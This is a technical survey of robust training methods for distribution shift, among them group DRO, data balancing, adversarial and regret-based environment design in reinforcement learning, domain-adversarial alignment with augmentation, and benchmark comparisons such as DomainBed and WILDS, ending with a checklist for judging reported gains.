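Suppose the adversary may triple the weight of any film, and models are judged by the proportion of films they misdiagnose. The adversary does the most harm by tripling the weight of every film the model misdiagnoses, which raises an error rate of 10% to 30% and one of 20% to 60%. The model with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless both reach 100%, so the adversary never changes which model is best.

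Reweighting whole hospitals can change it. Suppose hospital A supplies 90% of the films and hospital B supplies 10%:

| Model | Error at A | Error at B | Ordinary error | After reweighting films | After reweighting hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 6.8% | 20.4% | 50% |

Training against the adversary that reweights films selects model 2, as does ordinary training. Training against the adversary that reweights hospitals selects model 1, because that adversary can't raise the weight of B's wrong diagnoses without raising the weight of B's correct ones.

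Networks train on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, not on the error rate, but Hu and colleagues show that using such a loss doesn't fix the method. For yes-or-no tasks, any solution reached by reweighting individual examples is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large mistakes more. The steeper loss makes the model sensitive to outliers, so a film with the wrong label, for instance, can receive a lot of weight.

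They compared the methods using linear classifiers on eight datasets, with the classes as groups. Reweighting single examples gave a higher ordinary error than ordinary training on all eight. On the Adult dataset of census records, the error under the worst change in class proportions was 30.4% with either ordinary training or reweighted examples, and 19.1% with reweighted classes. Reweighting classes raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

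### Balancing the data without an adversary

If rare groups cause the problem, a practitioner could make all the groups equally common. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried two ways of doing this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 training images on Waterbirds. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often.

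They also used two text collections. In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts, implies or is neutral towards another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue for contradiction. In CivilComments the task is to detect toxic comments, and the clue is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
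| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Reweighted groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampled groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

The three methods that use group labels perform within noise of each other on every dataset except MultiNLI. Subsampling took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. It also hardly depended on strong regularization. Without early stopping or a strong weight penalty, its average score fell by 1.5 points, while group DRO's fell by 10.3.

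*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why discarding data can help. A maximum-margin linear classifier places its boundary according to the most extreme examples. When extreme values are fairly common, a larger group supplies more of them and pushes the boundary towards the smaller group. Discarding data to make the groups equal in size removes this effect.

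On MultiNLI, group DRO was 8.4 points ahead of the best balancing method. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the misleading words, so a model can't rely on them most of the time. Yet balancing the groups by subsampling discards more than 95% of the data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that group DRO does better because it can correct this mild problem without entirely removing the correlation between those words and the label. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that equal sampling failed on MultiNLI, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

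Ordinary training did far better here than in the earlier study, where its highest worst-group accuracies were 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, the mean score over the four collections fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 10.4 for subsampling and 14.9 for group DRO. A hospital group with a limited budget should therefore label the groups in its validation films first. Subsampling is a sensible first method to try, or group DRO if subsampling would discard most of the data.

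All these methods aim for a low loss in every group, which isn't always possible. Suppose one hospital's films are so blurred that no model can do better than chance, which means a loss of 0.69 on balanced classes. Group DRO keeps raising that hospital's weight, which reduces the influence of the other hospitals, even though the model learns nothing from more training on the blurred films. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss that any model could achieve there would avoid the problem. Researchers who train agents in simulation had the same problem and developed this remedy.

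### Opponents for simulated robots

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, called the *return*. A robot that learns to walk in a simulator may fall over in the real world, where friction and weight differ. Here the simulator is the source domain and the real world is the target.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat such differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion. They train a second agent to apply forces at chosen points, such as the foot of a hopping robot. Whenever the robot earns a reward $r_t$ at time $t$, its opponent earns $-r_t$, so with $\mu$ and $\nu$ for their policies, training looks for

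$$\max_\mu\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb E_{\mu,\nu}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

The robot learns for several iterations against a fixed opponent, then the opponent learns for several iterations against a fixed robot, and the cycle repeats. The limit on the opponent's force plays the same role as the radius of the ball in training on perturbed examples. If the limit is zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it is too high, the opponent can always stop the robot from completing its task.

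Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks. On four of them, the adversarially trained policies earned higher average returns than policies trained with a standard method, even with no opponent present at test time. On the fifth, balancing a pendulum, both did equally well. They also report better performance when the robot's mass or the friction changed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) likewise found that training with adversaries improved returns when nothing disturbed the agent. The opponent may therefore help partly by exposing the agent to a wider variety of situations during training.

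A policy trained against a single opponent can also come to rely on that opponent's behavior. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to push against a steady wind. When the wind stops, the robot keeps pushing and may lose its balance. Training against a population of opponents makes this less likely, because a robot that learns to cancel one force becomes vulnerable to an opponent pushing another way. In the paper's tests, new adversaries could exploit policies trained against one opponent, while policies trained against a population resisted them.

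The opponent can also learn faster than the robot. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), this produces overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Later methods limit the opponent with constraints from control theory, which need extra tuning, or let it interfere only with the robot's own actions.

### Why regret is a better goal than failure

The problem is worse when the adversary designs the whole environment. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, study an agent that learns to find the goal in a maze while an adversary places the walls. Suppose the adversary can choose among four mazes, and reaching the goal sooner earns a higher return:

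| Maze | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short corridor with one turn | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Long maze | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary trained to minimize the agent's return walls off the goal. Every action then earns a return of 0, so the agent can't learn which actions are better. *Regret* is the best possible return minus the agent's return. An adversary trained to maximize regret picks the short corridor, which the agent usually fails but could learn to solve. Once the agent earns the best possible return there, 0.8, its regret falls to 0 and the adversary moves on to the long maze. The mazes get harder as the agent improves, without anyone specifying a schedule.

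Nobody knows the best possible return in a new maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, works as follows:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The main agent and the second agent each try it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the main agent's average return.
4. Training rewards the adversary and the second agent for raising this number, and the main agent for lowering it.

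If the maze is unsolvable, both agents and the adversary earn 0. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the adversary and the second agent jointly play their best response, and the main agent can't improve its own result, the main agent's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They don't prove that training reaches such a point. If the second agent is no better than the main one, the estimated regret is close to zero even for a maze a better agent could solve.

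The choice of goal also affects which final policy looks best. In one example, policy A earns 0 in both of two environments, while policy B earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. A ranks higher under a worst-case rule, because 0 is better than −1. The largest regret is 100 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks higher under a regret rule. Averaging can also mislead. In another example, with five environments, it favours policies that earn 80 on average but sometimes fail over one that earns 75 in every environment and always succeeds.

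The researchers compared PAIRED with a pure worst-case adversary and with *domain randomization*, which varies the environment at random. They tested each method in 50 trials on each of several mazes designed by people. On the Labyrinth maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, the worst-case adversary's in 10% and those trained on random mazes in none. On the hardest maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. In a test with a hopping robot, the worst-case adversary drove the return to zero once the researchers stopped limiting the force it could apply, while PAIRED kept the task solvable.

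### Whether adversaries beat random variation

Random variation can work better than these maze results suggest. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) credits it with strong results in robotics and in the magnetic control of fusion plasmas. Most newer methods also generate environments at random instead of training an adversary to build them. They estimate the agent's regret on each environment and train on those with the highest scores. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses two such methods. Prioritized level replay (PLR) stores high-regret environments and trains on them. ACCEL also creates new environments by making small random edits to stored ones.

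These methods depend on how well they can estimate regret. Computing true regret requires the optimal policy, so, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains, practical methods use substitutes. One substitute is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate in an environment. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. The methods also depend on finding good environments. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) says that adaptive methods have beaten simple randomization, but that replay struggles as environments grow, because random generation rarely produces the hardest cases, such as mazes that require a key.

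Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, ran a broad comparison on five simulated four-legged robots. They trained each robot with 14 methods, five times per method, on terrain with adjustable slopes, steps, gaps and bumps. The table gives success rates, in percent, on seven kinds of structured terrain that no method used in training. Success means walking a set distance without falling:

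| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random terrain, full range | 52.5 | 30.2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 9.9 |
| Random terrain, easy only | 55.4 | 38.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 8.0 |
| Random terrain, mixed difficulty | 58.5 | 42.5 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 11.8 |
| Success-based curriculum | 58.9 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 42.8 | 11.9 |
| PLR | 55.1 | 38.3 | 24.1 | 37.0 | 10.2 |
| ACCEL | 57.5 | 45.1 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 17.1 |
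| PAIRED | 50.4 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 | 14.9 |

The success-based curriculum, common in robotics, makes a terrain harder when at least half of the attempts succeed and easier when the robot travels too short a distance. It uses no adversary and no estimate of regret.

On four of the five robots, PAIRED did worse than training on random terrain of mixed difficulty, although it simulated twice as many steps. On random terrain of low difficulty, it also did worse than PLR on four robots, so its weakness is not specific to unfamiliar terrain.

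Selecting environments by estimated regret did better than building them with an adversary. ACCEL starts from the same easy terrain as the method in the second row of the table, and it scored 2 to 10 points higher on all five robots. Compared with training on random terrain of mixed difficulty, ACCEL scored 3 to 6 points higher on four robots and one point lower on the fifth. Much of the apparent benefit of an adaptive method can therefore come from including easier terrain, which requires no extra resources. Training on random terrain from the full range did significantly worse than the best method in every test, even when the test terrain came from exactly the same range. Such terrain is often too hard for an untrained policy to learn from, much like a maze with no path to the goal.

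Gilewicz and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of terrain for each robot, 20 tests in all, and no method was best in every test. The success-based curriculum was best, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 tests, and ACCEL in 11. Some of these rankings could change, because each method had only five runs and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. One variant of PAIRED, in which the two agents also learn to imitate each other, had the highest success rate on Spot's unfamiliar terrain, 23.2%, but succeeded only 0.1% of the time on Go2's.

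## Combining the methods and comparing them with ordinary training

Hiding the domain makes the training environments look more alike to the model, while perturbing the data makes them more varied. These aims conflict in Sicilia and colleagues' bound on error for unknown targets, because aligning the sources shrinks the set of distributions that a target must be close to for the bound to stay low. A newer bound separates the features that need alignment from those that need more variety.

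### Features that alignment can't see

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, divide the features of a representation into three groups:

- Domain-invariant features have the same distribution in every source and every possible target.
- Spurious invariant features have the same distribution in every source but a different one in some target.
- Domain-variant features differ between sources.

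Suppose three source hospitals each use a different make of machine, but all store films with white bones on a black background. A fourth hospital stores its films inverted. The make of machine is a domain-variant feature, so a domain classifier can detect it and the encoder learns to hide it. The colour scale is a spurious invariant feature. It is the same at all three sources, so the domain classifier can't use it to tell them apart, and the adversarial training doesn't push the encoder to drop it.

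This changes if the practitioner inverts some of the training films and treats them as a new domain. The colour scale then differs between domains, so the adversary can push the encoder to drop it. If the practitioner instead inverts a third of the films from every hospital but keeps the hospitals as domain labels, the colour scale still doesn't predict the hospital. The label predictor can learn to handle both colour scales, but the adversary doesn't help it do so.

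The bound has one term for each way a predictor $h$ can fail on a target $T$. For sources $S_i$ with weights $\pi_i$ that add up to 1, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\sum_i\pi_i\,\varepsilon_{S_i}(h)+L\Big(\tfrac13\min_{Q\in\mathcal O_V}d_V(T,Q)+\tfrac13\max_{i,j}d_V(S_i,S_j)+\tfrac B3R+\Delta\Big)$$

The distance $d_V$ measures differences between two domains' variant features, but only to the extent that some predictor responds to them. The set $\mathcal O_V$ contains the distributions whose average distance from the sources is no greater than the largest distance between any two sources. The constant $L$ converts errors in the predicted probability into loss.

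| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\sum_i\pi_i\varepsilon_{S_i}(h)$ | Error on the sources | Ordinary training |
| $\min d_V(T,Q)$ | Distance from the target to the nearest covered distribution | Alignment |
| $\max d_V(S_i,S_j)$ | Largest distance between two sources | Alignment |
| $B\,R$ | Response to spurious invariant features ($R$), times the largest difference between target and source densities there ($B$) | Augmentation that changes those features |
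| $\Delta$ | Differences between the domains' labelling rules | Neither |

Perfect alignment leaves no feature that varies between the sources, so both distance terms become zero. Augmentation can move features out of the spurious group, which lowers $R$ or leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. But they also describe how augmentation can make things worse: if it changes only features that already vary between the sources, it may increase the distance between the sources without lowering $R$.

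A version of the bound for finite samples adds terms that shrink as the sources provide more data. The term for spurious features doesn't shrink, because more films from the same three hospitals would still all show bones as white.

### How far to trust the bound

The theory covers yes-or-no tasks in which the domain-invariant features completely determine the label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold where labels depend on domain-specific cues. They also assume that the loss is at most a constant times the error in the predicted probability. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition, although they say it does, because it grows without limit as the predicted probability of the correct label approaches zero.

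Their definition of augmentation also requires the altered data to come from domains that are either sources or possible targets. An inverted film qualifies if some hospital stores its films that way, but a film altered along a loss gradient may not.

Alignment can also move a problem from one term to another instead of solving it. Suppose an encoder makes films from three makes of machine look alike, but films from a fourth make still look different. The remaining difference is now the same in every source and different in the target, which makes it a spurious invariant feature.

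The most serious gap appears in the paper's example where every source image shows a black cat or a white dog, and every target image shows a white cat or a black dog. The paper classifies colour as spurious. But its definitions compare the distribution of each feature separately, so if cats and dogs are equally common, colour counts as domain-invariant because half the animals are black in every domain. A predictor that uses only colour makes no source errors, and if colour and shape are the only features, every other term in the bound is also zero. Yet the predictor gets every target image wrong. The bound therefore needs the joint distribution of the features to match, which is the same weakness that lets ordinary alignment swap the classes.

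### What the experiments measured

To test whether variety helps, Wang and colleagues used MixStyle. This method mixes the averages and spreads of network features between images from different domains, which creates new styles without adding images. They trained a network on three domains and tested it on a fourth. Average target accuracies over three runs, in percent, were:

| Collection | No mixing | Mixing two sources | Mixing all three |
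| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 62.3 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| PACS | 75.1 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Office-Home | 61.9 | 62.0 | 62.8 |

Mixing improved accuracy substantially on digits, from 37.0% to 63.7% with MNIST-M as the target, but barely helped on Office-Home. Mixing all three sources creates more new domains but also alters more of the images, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

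They then compared MixStyle, alignment, both and neither on the twelve possible targets. The alignment method penalized the optimal transport distance between sources instead of using a domain classifier. On seven targets, each method helped and the combination did best, and an eighth showed roughly the same pattern. On MNIST and on Office-Home's product pictures, neither method helped by itself. On the paintings in PACS, alignment alone did not help. On the photographs, alignment made the result worse and raised the training error considerably, possibly because it removed information about the categories.

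However, their measure was target error minus source training error, which can shrink without any drop in target error. For example, if alignment raises training error from 2% to 10% and leaves target error at 30%, the gap falls from 28 points to 20. The paper shows these results only as curves of the gap, so they are weak evidence that the combination raises target accuracy.

### Adult brain scans altered to look like newborns'

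*Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* tests the combination with an actual domain classifier. The task is to reconstruct a brain image from a fraction of the usual measurements, which shortens the scan. Scans of newborns are scarce, and their contrast between white and grey matter is the reverse of that in adult scans.

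The researchers trained on 50 adult scans and tested on 30 newborn scans that they had not used for training or tuning. To imitate newborn scans, they grouped the pixels of each adult image by brightness into three approximate tissue types, swapped the brightness of white and grey matter, and softened the boundaries. The domain classifier had to distinguish original images from altered ones. Each batch contained an image and its altered copy.

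This pairing avoids one of the main problems with hiding the domain. An image and its altered copy show the same patient, so a diagnostic version of the method would have equal prevalence in both domains. Both images would also have a known label, which discourages the encoder from swapping the classes.

The results below give structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher is better:

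| Training | Newborns, 4× faster: similarity | PSNR | Newborns, 8× faster: similarity | PSNR | Adults, 4× faster: PSNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original adult scans | 0.866 | 32.68 | 0.766 | 26.26 | 38.03 |
| With altered copies | 0.895 | 33.49 | 0.814 | 29.56 | 38.37 |
| With altered copies and the adversary | 0.924 | 33.98 | 0.848 | 29.43 | 35.29 |

At the lower speed, the altered copies and the adversary each improved similarity by 0.029. At the higher speed, the altered copies raised PSNR by 3.3 decibels, while the adversary lowered it slightly. The adversary also lowered PSNR on adult scans by 3.1 decibels, roughly doubling the squared error. That loss may be acceptable for a model used only for newborns, but not for one used across the whole hospital.

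A specialist in newborn medicine also judged the images. At the lower speed, she found all three models adequate and the combined one best. She ranked the model trained only on original scans above the one trained with altered copies, the reverse of their order by score. At the higher speed, no model was good enough for clinical use. The study reports one model per method, so its results show variation across patients but not between training runs. It also doesn't compare these methods with generic alterations, such as random contrast changes, so the benefit may not come from the resemblance to newborns.

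### What happens when adversarial training is simply added

Another combination aims to protect an adapted model against attacks, which are small changes to an image that someone designs to cause a wrong answer. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, started with CDAN, the method whose domain classifier also sees the predicted class. They then added training on attacked images in several ways. Average target accuracies on Office-31, in percent, were:

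| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDAN | 88.2 | 34.7 |
| CDAN with adversarial training | 69.9 | 59.1 |
| The same, with a penalty for changed predictions | 78.8 | 63.9 |
| Two-step method (DART) | 88.0 | 87.4 |

Simply adding adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 18 points. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 35.8% with the better camera as the source and Amazon's product pictures as the target. CDAN also lost 12 points on Office-Home and 17 on VisDA. But UPA, an adaptation method that trains on its own predicted labels, lost only 1.8 points on Office-31.

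Huang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the lack of target labels. If the model wrongly calls an image a stapler, requiring the same answer for the attacked copy reinforces the mistake. Their results don't fit this explanation well. The version in the third row, which penalizes changed predictions, lost less accuracy than the version in the second row, which aligns attacked target images with attacked source images but has no such penalty. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, and this may explain more of the drop than the missing labels do.

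DART trains for domain adaptation and adversarial robustness in separate steps. It first trains an ordinary CDAN model and freezes it. It then trains a second network to reproduce the frozen model's answer for each target image, whether or not the image has been attacked. The second network can't undo the adaptation, because the answers it learns to copy are fixed.

The accuracy of 87.4% under attack is probably too high, because the researchers trained and tested the method on the same target images. When they used true target labels to train the first model, the second reached 100% on unaltered images, which suggests how much it can memorize. On one pair, DART also scored higher on attacked images (94.7%) than on unaltered ones (94.1%). An attack can always leave an image unchanged, so one that found the worst case would never raise accuracy. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of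 four attacks, DART scored 84.9% and plain adversarial training 25.8%. Training in two steps therefore looks better than adding both losses at once, but this needs to be confirmed on new target images.

### DomainBed: the same conditions for every method

A combination of methods can outperform each method alone and still do no better than well-tuned ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite, DomainBed, to compare methods fairly with ordinary training. It contains seven datasets: coloured digits, rotated digits, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, camera-trap photographs from four locations (TerraIncognita) and a large set of images in six styles (DomainNet). Within each dataset, each domain in turn serves as the unseen target.

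Every method gets the same network, the same image augmentation and 20 random settings for each target, and the whole procedure runs three times. DomainBed then offers three rules for choosing among the settings. The first uses accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second uses accuracy on a training domain that the model didn't see. The third uses target labels, but only once per setting, at the end of training. The averages over the seven collections, in percent, were:

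| Method | Settings chosen on source images | Settings chosen on target images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 65.6 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 68.0 |

Neither adversarial method beat ordinary training, and CORAL beat it by less than a point. Using target labels to choose settings raised the score of ordinary training by 2.1 points, more than twice CORAL's advantage. Tuning a new method on the target while copying the baseline from the first column can therefore produce a reported gain of about two points even if the method is no better than ordinary training.

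Average accuracy is a harsh test of group DRO, which is designed to protect accuracy on the worst source, not to raise the mean. It is a fairer test of DANN, which is designed to be accurate on a new domain.

### A rerun in 2026

Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, retrained ordinary training and twelve alternatives under a single protocol based on DomainBed. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 and three runs on four of the collections. The table compares their averages with the DomainBed averages for the same four, with settings chosen on source images:

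| Method | DomainBed | Rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 68.9 | 68.7 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 67.9 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 70.3 | 66.9 |

Ordinary training scored almost the same in both, but CORAL went from best to worst. CORAL's whole deficit in the rerun comes from TerraIncognita, where it scored 41.6% and ordinary training scored 49.0%. The two methods' averages on the other three collections were within 0.1 points of each other. Because the ranking depends so heavily on one collection, it is a poor basis for choosing a method.

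The adversarial method's lead of 0.2 points is well within the noise. If the reported spreads are standard errors, the uncertainty in that difference is about 0.3 points. Only one other method beat ordinary training, by 0.7 points, and the lowest score was 63.9%.

Chen and Seghouane report 69.5% for their own method, which looks for directions of variation that the domains share. They describe a search over its settings but no similar search for the other methods, so its 0.8-point lead may partly reflect better tuning.

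### When unlabelled target data are available

Methods tested on DomainBed are trained without target images, but domain-adversarial training was originally designed to use them. WILDS, a group of datasets with shifts between real hospitals, cameras and regions, offers a more relevant test. In 2021, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled images to it in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*.

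One of its tasks is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Ordinary training with standard image augmentation scored 82.0%, CORAL 77.9% and DANN 68.4%. Results on this task vary by several points between runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but there is no sign that the adversary helped. On camera-trap photographs, ordinary training had a macro F1 score of 32.2, DANN 31.9 and CORAL 27.9.

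Other methods also benefited from the unlabelled images. Self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on them, reached 86.7% on the tumour task. Pretraining the network on unlabelled tissue images reached 91.4%. A hospital with an archive of unlabelled films should therefore compare DANN with these methods as well as with training that ignores the archive.

### Whether pretraining has closed the gap

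Changing the pretrained network often matters more than changing the training method. In the 2026 rerun, Chen and Seghouane also trained their own method on newer networks:

| Network | PACS | TerraIncognita | Average of four collections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 47.4 | 69.5 |
| DeiT-B, a vision transformer | 89.6 | 44.6 | 72.8 |
| VMamba-B, a state-space model | 91.2 | 57.7 | 76.6 |

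Using the best network added 7 points, while the method added 0.8 points on ResNet-50. The newer networks also trained for twice as many steps, which may explain some of the gain. The paper gives no results for ordinary training on these networks, so it's unclear whether alignment still helps a strong network. A newer network also isn't always better, since the transformer did worse than ResNet-50 on TerraIncognita.

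A pretrained network may also score well on an "unseen" domain because it has already seen similar images. The web contains many sketches, paintings and cartoons, which are the held-out styles in PACS. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by filtering a large web collection by style and training CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the filtered versions. They found that a significant part of CLIP's success on unusual styles comes from training on images in the same style as the test images.

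*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, by Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, reached a related conclusion by dividing the DomainBed test images according to how well the pretrained model already matched them with their labels. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but all the methods did poorly on the rest.

Pretraining has therefore narrowed the gap on common benchmarks, partly because the pretraining data includes images like those in the test domains. Anyone whose target images resemble those on the web benefits from this, but a hospital with an unusual scanner can't assume it will benefit as much, because its scans may resemble nothing in the pretraining data.

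### Whether the benchmarks test the right shift

Defenders of these methods can reply that benchmarks rarely contain the kind of shift the methods address. Removing a feature helps only if relying on it causes errors in the target domain. If the same clues identify dogs in both photographs and paintings, a model that uses all of them will do better on both than one that discards some.

DomainBed's coloured digits do contain such a shift. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the third. When the third domain is the target, a model that relies on colour fails badly.

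When settings were chosen using target images, invariant risk minimization averaged 67.7% over the three targets and ordinary training averaged 57.8%. When settings were chosen using source images, the scores were 52.0% and 51.5%. The advantage nearly disappeared because, on the first two domains, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average and shape only 75%. Choosing settings by source accuracy therefore favours models that use colour. The method can help with the shift it was designed for, but a practitioner without target labels may reject the settings that make it work.

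Limited data makes this harder. An invariance method can reject colour only because colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. With 100 images from each, the sampling error of that 10-point difference is 5 points. With 25 images from each, it is 10 points, so the method can't reliably distinguish an unstable feature from a stable one.

In 2025, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues developed the defence into a test of benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. If a benchmark penalises reliance on misleading features, models with higher source accuracy shouldn't consistently have higher target accuracy. In most of the popular benchmarks they examined, models with higher source accuracy did consistently have higher target accuracy. Ordinary training's success on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about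 shifts in which a useful clue becomes harmful.

Such shifts do occur outside artificial datasets. The pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues did worse at Indiana when the hospital strongly predicted the disease in its training data, though they didn't test whether an adversary would have prevented the drop. The defence explains why a method might help despite poor benchmark results, but whoever proposes the method still has to show that it does.

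### The least a claimed gain should show

A reader should expect at least the following from any paper or vendor that reports a gain:

1. A baseline of ordinary training with the same pretrained network, augmentation and number of training steps. If the new method uses unlabelled target data, the comparison should include self-training or pretraining on the same data.
2. The same number of settings for every method, and the same rule for choosing among them. If the rule uses target labels, the paper should say how many, and the baseline should have them too.
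3. Results with each part removed. For a combination, this means ordinary training, the altered data alone, the adversary alone where that is possible, and both together.
4. Several training runs per method, with the spread across runs. A spread across patients or test images answers a different question.
5. Accuracy on every target and on the original source. An average can hide a collapse on one collection, and a smaller gap between source and target can hide a worse model.
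6. Final test images that played no part in adaptation or tuning, and a check for similar images in the pretraining data.
7. Evidence that the shift is one the method can address, such as a feature that helps on the source and hurts on the target.
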